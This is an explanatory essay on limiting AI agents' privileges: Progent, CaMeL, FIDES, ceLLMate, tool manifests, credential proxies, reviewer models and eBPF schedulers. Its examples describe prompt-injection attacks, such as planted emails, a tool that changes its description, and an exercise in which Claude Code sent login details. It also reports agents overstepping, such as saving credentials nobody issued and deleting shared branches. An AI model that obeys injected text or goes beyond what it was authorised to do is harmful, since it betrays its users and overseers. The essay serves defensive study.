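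For instance, suppose a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. Conseca's model allows the agent to send email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it. Each rule comes with a one-sentence explanation that Alice or an expert can review.

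With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, almost the same number as with the loose fixed rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

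That exception shows a limit of the method. If Alice writes "do what my manager's email asks", the necessary permissions depend on an email that the rule-writing model isn't allowed to read. The model has to guess, and will either block legitimate work or allow too much. It can also write a rule narrower than the request. The rule about subjects, for example, would block Alice's reply to an urgent email headed "Server down". Some of Conseca's failures happened because it blocked steps that the tasks didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the basic agent in the test couldn't find another way to proceed.

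Context that the developer trusts may also be unsafe. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction. The user's request can also come from an attacker. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A model writing rules from that prompt might have allowed this, because the instruction was part of the user's request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

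*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that write software. Its system, CapScope, has a model predict which privileges the task will need before any text from the project is available. The prediction limits the privileges for the whole task, including those given to any helper agents. Text injected later can't raise this limit, but neither can the agent if it finds that the task legitimately needs something else.

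### How Progent changes its rules during a task

Progent lets the rules change as the agent learns more, but treats loosening them differently from tightening them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, and says what happens to a blocked call:

`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice", fallback: return an error message`

The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. By default, the fallback returns an error message so that the agent can try something else, but it can also stop the agent or ask the user.

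When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and substitutes the call's values into their conditions. It checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the conditions of at least one "allow" rule hold. This check does not use a language model.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the changes with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. A model proposes three more permissions: to read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. When the lookup returns the name "alice", the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a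 stranger. The rules don't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that proposes these changes has to read untrusted text, so it could propose a harmful one. Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(R) be the set of all tool calls that the rules R allow. A change from R to R′ is a narrowing if

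A(R′) ⊆ A(R)

and otherwise it is an expansion. In effect, the solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones block. A change that removes ten permissions and adds one is still an expansion. Narrowings take effect at once, while expansions need approval, which can come from a person or from settings chosen beforehand. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

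A(R₀) ⊇ A(R₁) ⊇ A(R₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It guarantees that an attacker can't add permissions without approval, but the solver can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. In the example, the three useful permissions and the attempt to forward the inbox all originated in emails, and whoever approves expansions has to tell them apart.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also cause harm. If an attacker makes the Slack lookup return the wrong name, the model might limit posts to the attacker's account. The agent gains no authority, because the earlier rules already allowed posts to that account, but it can no longer post to the right person.

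On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues report that it preserved the agent's task completion rate both with and without attacks. They had the system approve every expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial rules, left unchanged, cut attack success to 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection came from the trusted request. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, although Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6 per cent of proposed changes were expansions, so such a reviewer would face far fewer prompts than one who approved every action.

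These figures exclude two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. Shi and colleagues consider them outside Progent's scope because booking a hotel is part of the task. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

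*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could loosen Progent's rules during an update. The criticism seems to concern an earlier version that had no solver. In the latest version, it applies only if the approver accepts the change. Shi and colleagues tested this case by approving every expansion while injected text urged the model to widen the rules, and attack success rose only slightly. The critics also point out that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The solver can't correct those mistakes.

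### Rules learned from past use

If an agent has done a kind of task many times, its records show which tools it used. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) use such records in AgentWarden, a system that runs on top of the personal agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw offers at least 15 tools in every session, but in their baseline, summarizing a document needed only one.

AgentWarden sorts each session into one of six types, such as summarizing or web research, based on the user's first message. When confidence in the type is low, which happened in about 12 per cent of sessions, it allows only reading. A learned model then picks the tools for that type. Its training rewards completed tasks and penalizes unused tools and blocked calls. AgentWarden removes the other tools from the agent's instructions and blocks them in OpenClaw's settings. A separate checker examines each call before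 it runs, first with fixed rules and then, for some tools, with a small language model.

In a test with 500 generated tasks, 100 of them hostile, the agent's own model refused 54 of the hostile tasks and AgentWarden blocked 38. The other 8 passed, though Sidik and Rokach describe those attempts as benign. The checker also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, an error they attribute to unbalanced training examples.

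On AgentDojo, however, AgentWarden barely reduced successful attacks. Their success rate fell from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent across 949 cases, while task completion without attacks fell from 90.7 to 89.7 per cent. Sidik and Rokach say that these attacks arrive in tool results, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. But Progent also governs only tool calls, and it stopped nearly all of the attacks it faced on the same benchmark. The two tests used different models, so their starting rates aren't comparable, but the difference in improvement is large enough to matter.

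A likelier explanation is that AgentWarden mostly chooses whole tools. An agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, and an attacker can use the same tool to pay someone else. Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that chose whole tools for each task, and it completed fewer tasks and let through more attacks than Progent. The number of unused tools can therefore be a misleading measure of privilege. For the shop, limiting the amount of a refund would matter much more than removing ten harmless tools.

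Records of past use have another weakness, because what the agent did may differ from what it should have been able to do. If a shop has never had a product recall, rules learned from its records might block the agent from handling the first one. If the agent has routinely read whole customer records without needing them, the rules might continue to allow it.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

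Access rules on tools lose much of their value if the sandbox contains a password, because a script can use the password without calling the tool. Microsoft's first design for Azure SRE Agent kept the agent's control program, tools and credentials on one machine. During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired, so the agent asked a researcher to complete a new login and saved the credentials. The agent wasn't acting maliciously, but it now held credentials that its control program hadn't issued.

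Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine and has moved the control program and the credentials outside it. When a program in the virtual machine needs to log in to a service, it receives a handle, a string that grants no access by itself. The program puts the handle in its request in place of a credential. A proxy outside the virtual machine checks each request and replaces the handle with a short-lived credential before forwarding the request. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for adding changes to one GitHub project doesn't let the agent open another project.

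The handle works roughly like a capability, but for services that expect ordinary passwords and tokens. The proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base because it can use every credential it manages. It also doesn't prevent a bad request that uses the right credential for the right destination.

Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. In another incident, Azure SRE Agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, though such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognizes.

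How long a credential lasts also matters. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping privileges minimal over their whole lifetime. Even if every call is authorized, a permission can outlast the task that needed it. According to Microsoft's documentation, its standard cloud tokens last about an hour, so one issued for a two-minute job would leave about 58 minutes for someone to misuse it. A token that works for only one call avoids this.

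The shop also needs to be able to cancel an agent's access quickly. If the agent uses an employee's login, cancelling that login also locks the employee out, so people may hesitate to do it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork instead gives its virtual machine a separate token with fewer rights for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's account.

The service that issues a token determines how narrow the token's access can be. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. OAuth divides access into scopes, such as "read mail" or "read and send mail", and some scopes include others. MiniScope, a system proposed in 2025, uses these relationships to find the least access that an agent's tools need. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope first ranks scopes by which ones contain others. If the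 ranking leaves more than one option, MiniScope assigns each a weight and uses integer programming, a method of optimizing over whole-number choices, to pick the one with the lowest weight.

The principle of least privilege can fail to determine which scope to grant. Suppose a delivery tool needs the address on an order. One scope gives it the addresses on all orders, and another gives it everything about a single order. Neither scope includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights someone has assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its lowest-weight answer is the only one.

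The refund agent doesn't hold the payment key, but it needs another key to use the supplier's model. The shop can have a proxy add that key to outgoing requests, so that a script in the sandbox can't copy it and use it elsewhere at the shop's expense.

### Plugins, skills and tool servers

Developers often give agents tools that strangers wrote. Many of these tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. A tool server often runs on the user's computer with all the user's privileges, so a server meant only to look up maps could also read private files.

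Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, propose that each tool server come with a permission manifest listing the files, network addresses and other resources it needs, similar to the permissions Android apps declare. AgentBound runs the server in a restricted environment and blocks access to anything not on the list. In one example from the paper, a malicious server is presented as a Google Maps tool but contacts a different address. If its manifest lists only Google's address, AgentBound blocks that connection, whatever the agent has been told.

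Writing manifests by hand would be tedious, so Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from the source code of the 296 most popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Those who replied confirmed 80.9 per cent as correct without changes, and said that the list of available permissions covered everything their servers needed. Enforcing the manifests added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

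A fifth of the manifests that honest developers reviewed still needed correction. A manifest generated from malicious code might list the malicious address as one the server needs, so someone who understands the tool's purpose has to check the manifest against it. Bühler and colleagues also acknowledge that a manifest can't prevent misuse of the permissions it grants. For example, a mail server that is allowed to send mail can still send the wrong mail.

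Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of them and found 6,590, or about one in ten, that could take actions beyond the user's task. Restricting those actions to the tasks that needed them prevented 88.56 per cent of the violations that the test triggered. Limits set for each task are finer than those in a manifest, because an action may be appropriate for one use of a skill and excessive for another.

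Approval at installation is also less reliable for remote tools. Users can keep the version they inspected when a tool is installed on their own computer, but a remote tool's owner can change it at any time. Anthropic therefore warns that a decision made at installation may no longer apply. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack in which a weather tool behaves well at first, then changes its description after the third use to tell the agent to look for secret keys. Microsoft found that a tool server connected to Azure SRE Agent could expand what it offered after approval, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. Microsoft has since fixed this.

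The shop could save a copy of each remote tool's description when it approves the tool and stop using the tool if the description changes. This would catch the altered weather tool, but not a tool that keeps its description and starts storing the data it receives. It is safer to send a remote tool only data that the shop would be willing to let the tool's owner keep. Anthropic recommends trying tools from outside its own reviewed directory on fake data first.

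### The refund agent's rules for one request

Suppose a customer logs in, selects order 4417 and writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The order contains the kettle at £38 and a lamp at £64. In a notation like Progent's, the agent's rules are:

```
allow read_order      when order == 4417 and fields in [items, prices, delivery_date]
allow request_refund  when order == 4417 and amount <= amount_paid
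allow send_reply      when order == 4417
```

Anything else is blocked. The order service, the payment program and the mailer each enforce their own rule outside the agent's sandbox. The agent doesn't receive the customer's address, because the mailer looks it up. The payment program finds the amount paid, £102, in the order record. The limits of £200 per refund and £5,000 per day still apply.

Rules like these examine one call at a time, so they wouldn't stop the agent from requesting the same refund repeatedly. The payment program prevents duplicate refunds by paying only once for each order token. The mailer can likewise accept only one reply per token. The dispatcher cancels the token once the reply is sent, or after an hour if the agent gets stuck.

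The developer wrote the three lines in advance, and the dispatcher fills in the order number that the customer selected, so no model writes any part of them. This works because the agent has only one job. An assistant with varied tasks, such as booking flights and reconciling accounts, would need something closer to Progent.

Suppose the customer adds that this is her second cracked kettle, and that the first was on order 4102. The agent tries to read that order to check, but the order service denies the request, even though the order is hers and reading it would harm nobody. A member of staff has to look it up, which delays her refund. The shop could let customers select more than one of their own orders, and the dispatcher could then issue a token for each.

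The same rules also grant too much. The customer has complained only about the kettle, but the agent is allowed to refund the whole £102, including £64 for a lamp that works. The shop could ask customers to select the damaged item as well, which would lower the limit to £38. A dishonest customer could still select the lamp, and the agent could pay £38 for a kettle that isn't cracked.

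## Checking actions and data flows before they take effect

The agent's rules allow a refund of £38 on order 4417, whatever led the agent to request it. The rules cover which tool the agent calls and with which values, but not where those values came from. This gap matters most for text. Suppose the shop lets the agent read staff notes on each order so that it can pass doubtful claims to a person, and one note says that staff suspect the customer of fraud. The agent may read the note and write to the customer, but it shouldn't copy the note into its reply.

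A sandbox has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a misled agent can put sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary. In the Cowork case mentioned earlier, an outsider reported to Anthropic that a user's files could reach someone else's account through the company's own service, which the sandbox had to allow. Anthropic's proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it checks both a request's destination and whose account it uses.

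Information-flow control applies this idea to all of an agent's data. It attaches labels to each value and combines the labels whenever values are combined. An integrity label records who could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Many systems use only two levels of each, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as trusted or untrusted and public or secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also use sets of people. For a text made from x and y:

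readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The customer and the staff may read the customer's email, but only the staff may read the note. So only the staff may read a reply based on both, and the mailer can block it from going to the customer without interpreting its text. This restriction is narrower than Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file, because the agent can still send a reply based on the email alone.

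Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the agent has read a customer's email, everything it writes is untrusted, including its next tool call. A rule that only trusted data may trigger a payment would therefore block every refund. Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

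### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and proposes an extension. A "privileged" model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It writes the program before any tool has run, so the emails and files the program will handle can't influence what the model writes. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an answer in the form the program specifies.

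An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. (CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they aren't the access tokens described earlier.) Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a short function that allows or denies the call.

Simon Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. By itself, it protects the sequence of steps but not the values those steps use. Suppose a program looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. A hostile post in the channel can't add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the channel, so a rule can block the message.

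The privileged model also has to plan for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the model needs a description of what each tool returns, because CaMeL's program must already contain the code to handle the result, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt. These descriptions have to be written only once for each set of tools.

### One refund through CaMeL

The customer's email can't serve as the trusted request. The shop supplies that itself, using the order number from the dispatcher: "Handle the email about order 4417. If an item arrived damaged, refund its price. Then reply." The privileged model might write this program:

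```
email = read_email()
order = read_order(4417)
item = ask_reader("Which item arrived damaged?", email, choices=order.items)
if item:
    request_refund(order=4417, amount=order.prices[item])
reply = ask_reader("Write a reply", email, item)
send_reply(order=4417, text=reply)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and returns "kettle". The interpreter labels that answer with both the email and the order record as sources. The amount, £38, gets the same label because the email determined which price was taken from the order record. The `if` line depends on the email, so CaMeL also counts the email as an influence on the decision to pay.

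If the shop's payment rule allows no influence from the email, the agent can never pay a refund. A workable rule would require the order number to come from the shop's request, and let the email influence the amount only if that amount is the price of an item on the order.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to refund a different order and reveal the staff notes. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't call a tool and hasn't received the notes. Its first answer has to be an item on the order, so the most it can do there is choose the £64 lamp instead of the £38 kettle. Its reply is less restricted and could contain a false promise. If the program had also given it the staff notes, the reply's label would exclude the customer as a reader, and the mailer would block the reply.

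CaMeL limits what the email can affect, but doesn't check whether the customer's claim is true.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. Without attacks, an undefended agent completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks, while CaMeL's published result is 53.6 per cent. They also point out that CaMeL takes a lot of effort to set up, since it needs its own Python interpreter and separate rules for each kind of work.

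Others have rerun CaMeL with different results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The test compared the researchers' own system with an adapted version of CaMeL, and the adaptation may have caused some of the failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks, but they didn't test the same model without CaMeL.

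They also ran the same tasks through CaMeL and their own checker, and the results help to explain the failures. In 22 tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted under either system, which a better model might fix. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for breaking a rule, so a better model would help only if it could find another way to do the task. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

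Like Conseca, CaMeL offers little protection if the trusted request comes from an attacker. It also depends on correct labels and rules. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no proof that its labels capture every flow. They note that the labels can miss information conveyed when the program skips a step, and that the labels don't cover code around the interpreter. They built a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its labels spread correctly. As with seL4, the proof doesn't cover whether the rules are sensible.

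CaMeL's rules also apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "every customer gets a reply". A run-time monitor of the kind Schneider analysed can't enforce this either. But CaMeL writes the whole program before running it, so the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues can check every path through the program and reject one that never sends a reply. In one test, the extension caught seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the seven to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison isn't a fair one. A plan that passes the check can also still fail when it runs, for example because the mail server is down.

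### FIDES and the labels on a conversation

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose each action after the previous one, as an ordinary agent does. The conversation has a label. When a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a variable name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data.

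Sometimes the main model needs information about the hidden data. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email contains a meeting request. An isolated model reads the emails and returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into a new variable, which goes directly to the calendar. The main model receives only the yes or no, which a rule can allow because one bit can hardly contain an instruction.

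The shop refunds £38 if the answer to "Did the kettle arrive damaged?" is yes. Restricting the answer to yes or no prevents the email from changing the task, but a false yes still costs the shop the refund.

Two kinds of rule use the labels. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Costa and colleagues tested these rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

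| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks, they counted none against either, after excluding cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The security therefore came from the checks. Hiding data let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on, except in travel. The travel rules already allowed many tools to work with untrusted data, and GPT-4o's trouble with the variables outweighed the benefit of hiding it. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

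The attack result somewhat overstates how well FIDES would protect a real system, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and an operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. FIDES also tracks only direct copying and combining of data, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may learn something from its choices. It doesn't cover leaks through timing either. Garby and colleagues add that FIDES's exception for short answers is hard to audit, since a harmless answer and a real leak can look the same.

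### When the action is only a click

CaMeL and FIDES both need tools with a clear meaning, such as `request_refund`, but an agent that operates a web browser acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a click at the same place on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page, so a rule about clicks would be almost meaningless. Blocking one route to a page isn't enough either, because an agent can usually get there another way.

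ceLLMate therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to the website's server. However the agent reaches the checkout, placing an order on Amazon sends a recognizable request. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish a list that gives its important requests names such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder", along with ready-made rules. A model chooses the rules that fit the user's task before the agent visits any page, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then enforces them.

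A rule such as "place an order only if it costs at most $50" takes some care to enforce. The request may not include the total, so the extension has to read it from the page. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out immediately, the extension may read the old total, so ceLLMate slows the agent down. The agent could also place two orders of $49 each, and preventing this requires counting orders.

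To test ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues imitated an agent that an attacker fully controlled. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted harmful actions, such as deleting a project, on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. This is good evidence that ceLLMate blocks actions its rules don't allow, but the test didn't cover misuse of allowed actions. Meng and colleagues say ceLLMate can't stop such misuse, for example when an agent posts a harmful comment.

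The three models tested chose the right rules in at least 94 per cent of tasks. They did less well on shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, getting everything right in 81 to 97 per cent of those tasks. Checking requests added 7.25 to 15 per cent to page-loading time, depending on the length of the website's list. The main obstacle is probably adoption, since website owners have to write these lists and keep them up to date. If a list omits an important request, the agent has no more protection for that request than before.

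ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a browser agent with flow labels, which asked for a person's approval 1.84 times on average for each task it completed. SOPGuard, another defence in the same test, asked 0.22 times. The test assumed an ideal person who could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

### People and models as checkers

Most approval requests in Claude Code are harmless, so the 93 per cent approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer rate of 97 per cent and describes a more direct test. During a coding study, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more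 prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the fall in attention during a session is plausible and matches what Anthropic found in ordinary use. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, so they may be better at judging one whole plan than dozens of separate steps.

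Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic reviewer, a model that checks actions that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can influence its decisions. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first blocked.

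Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of these actions. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

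Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day, ten of them overeager:

overeager actions that pass: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

benign actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The reviewer would block about 48 actions, of which only about 8 would be overeager. This is tolerable if the agent can try another approach after a mistaken block, as Claude Code usually does. The first check alone would let through only 0.7 overeager actions but block about 850 benign ones.

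The estimate of 1.7 missed actions a day is uncertain because the 17 per cent miss rate comes from only about nine of 52 actions. A sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9 to 30 per cent, or between one and three missed actions a day. The sample also includes only overeager actions that an employee stopped or someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

Approval by a model is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule because it is not guaranteed to block any particular action. However, a model can judge things that labels don't capture, such as whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

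### Whether strict rules make agents too limited

The strongest argument against strict flow rules is that agents fail many more tasks under them. Task completion fell by about 29 percentage points with CaMeL in the GPT-4o comparison, and by 16 to 46 points with FIDES, depending on the kind of task. An operator may reasonably switch off a defence that makes agents fail half their tasks.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An unprotected agent completes them because it obeys what it reads, and an attacker can exploit the same behaviour. Another part comes from models that handle variables badly or write faulty programs. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024. Newer models may lose less, as the improvement in travel tasks suggests, but they still can't complete a task that the rules forbid.

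Other designs try to recover some of the lost tasks. *APPA* (2026) argues that ending a task whenever a flow breaks a rule leaves agents with no way to continue, and proposes ways to recover. It reports completion rates of 64.2 to 91 per cent, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The tests don't use AgentDojo, so these rates aren't comparable with CaMeL's. At least one author works for a company in this field. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same test, but attacks succeeded less often against CaMeL.

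Dividing the work between agents also helps, because untrusted data then affects fewer of them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce the loss but can't eliminate it. Its analysis suggests that declassification, a controlled way to relax a label, is needed. Each such exception requires somebody to judge that the data is safe, much like approving an expansion in Progent. Garby and colleagues make these exceptions explicit in their language, and prove that relaxing an integrity label doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

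The shop can avoid most of the loss because its agent has one job. A developer could write the seven-line program once and test it, so no model would have to plan each refund. The quarantined model would still read the email and write the reply. An assistant whose tasks change every hour would lose much more under the same restrictions, and its operator would need either a more flexible system or a smaller harm bound.

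## Running generated control policies behind a verifier and a fallback

The refund agent can wait for slow checks, but other policies have to make thousands of decisions a second. On the server that runs the shop's website, the scheduler, a part of the Linux kernel, decides every few microseconds which program each processor runs next. Even a small language model takes several milliseconds to answer, so neither a model nor a person can approve each decision.

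A model can still influence scheduling by writing the program that makes these choices, or by picking one from a list. Linux's default scheduler follows general rules that work well enough on most machines, but the shop might want one that favours customers' page requests over its nightly stock report. A scheduler written by a model is an untrusted policy running inside the kernel.

### How Linux runs a replaceable scheduler

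Since version 6.12, Linux has included sched_ext, which lets an administrator load a scheduler as a set of eBPF programs. *Extensible Scheduler Class*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes what happens when a process, such as the shop's web server, becomes ready to run. The kernel first calls the loaded scheduler's `select_cpu` function, which suggests a processor. The kernel ignores an invalid suggestion, such as a processor the process may not use. The kernel then calls `enqueue`, which usually puts the process in a queue. Each processor runs processes from its own local queue. If that queue is empty, the processor tries a global queue. If that is empty too, the kernel calls `dispatch`, which can bring in processes from queues the scheduler has created.

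The scheduler does all this through functions the kernel supplies, for instance to create a queue, insert a process into it or wake an idle processor. An operator can also limit the loaded scheduler to processes explicitly assigned to it, leaving the rest with the default scheduler.

The kernel removes the loaded scheduler and returns every process to the default one if it detects an error or if a process that is ready to run has waited too long. An operator can also trigger this from the keyboard. *sched_ext: Implement runnable task stall watchdog*, the kernel change that added the check on waiting times, includes a sample log in which one process had failed to run for 6.478 seconds. A bad scheduler could also delay this check, so the kernel uses the processor's regular timer to confirm that the check is still running.

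The shop can use this to limit the harm from stalls. If the limit is five seconds and the kernel checks every 2.5 seconds, a process could wait up to 7.5 seconds before the kernel steps in. If a start-up script reloads the same scheduler immediately, the wait can recur all day. Allowing only three loads a day would limit these waits to a total of 22.5 seconds a day. Linux kernel documentation lists counters that would help an operator notice the problem, including one for how often the kernel has switched to its fallback queues.

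The fallback can fail too. *sched_ext: Hook up hardlockup detector* (Heo, 2025) describes a large machine on which a scheduler puts every process in a single queue. The processors can compete so heavily for the queue's lock that one stops responding. Heo's patch makes the kernel try to remove the scheduler when this happens. But the fallback itself originally used one global queue, which could leave some large machines busy without making progress (Heo, *Improve bypass mode scalability*, 2025). The fallback is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and its developers have to test it on machines that a bad scheduler has already disrupted.

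### What the verifier proves

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how a verifier checks an eBPF program in two steps before the kernel loads it. The verifier first examines the program's structure and rejects instructions that can never run and loops, though newer versions accept loops that provably end. It then simulates the instructions along every possible path, tracking the values each register could hold. For example, a byte read from memory must be between 0 and 255. If the program then tests whether the byte is greater than 8, the verifier narrows the range to between 9 and 255 on the path where the test is true.

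The verifier uses these ranges to check that each memory access is safe. A program that reads the 13th byte of a network packet must first check that the packet is long enough. The verifier also distinguishes addresses from ordinary numbers. Adding two addresses gives a number, which the program may not use as an address. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point.

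The kernel functions a program may call depend on its type, so a program that filters network traffic gets a different set from one that traces events. The verifier checks that the arguments of each call are valid, but it relies on kernel developers to have made the functions themselves safe.

None of this makes a scheduler fair. Consider this one, written in simplified form:

```
enqueue(process):
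    if process is the web server: put it in queue A
    otherwise:                    put it in queue B

dispatch():
    run the next process from queue A
```

Each call ends quickly and uses only permitted memory, so a real version could pass the verifier. But the processes in queue B never run. The verifier examines one call at a time, so it misses starvation that appears only over a long series of calls. Schneider's analysis implies that no monitor can enforce "every process eventually runs", so the kernel sets a deadline and repairs the damage after a process misses it.

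A slightly different scheduler that runs the stock report for 4 milliseconds every 4 seconds would never miss the five-second deadline. But the report would get only 0.1 per cent of one processor, so ten minutes of work would take almost seven days. A verified scheduler can also waste processor time by leaving processors idle while work is waiting, or by moving processes between processors so often that they lose the data in each processor's fast memory.

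A more serious limit is that eBPF's safety rules, which the verifier enforces, aim to stop programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel, not to stop attacks (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*). Someone with full administrator rights has to install the program, and eBPF's design assumes that its purpose is known. A model that has read a prompt injection could write a program that violates that assumption. Researchers also keep finding flaws in the verifier, which, unlike seL4, has no complete proof of correctness. Passing the verifier is therefore weak evidence that a potentially hostile program is safe.

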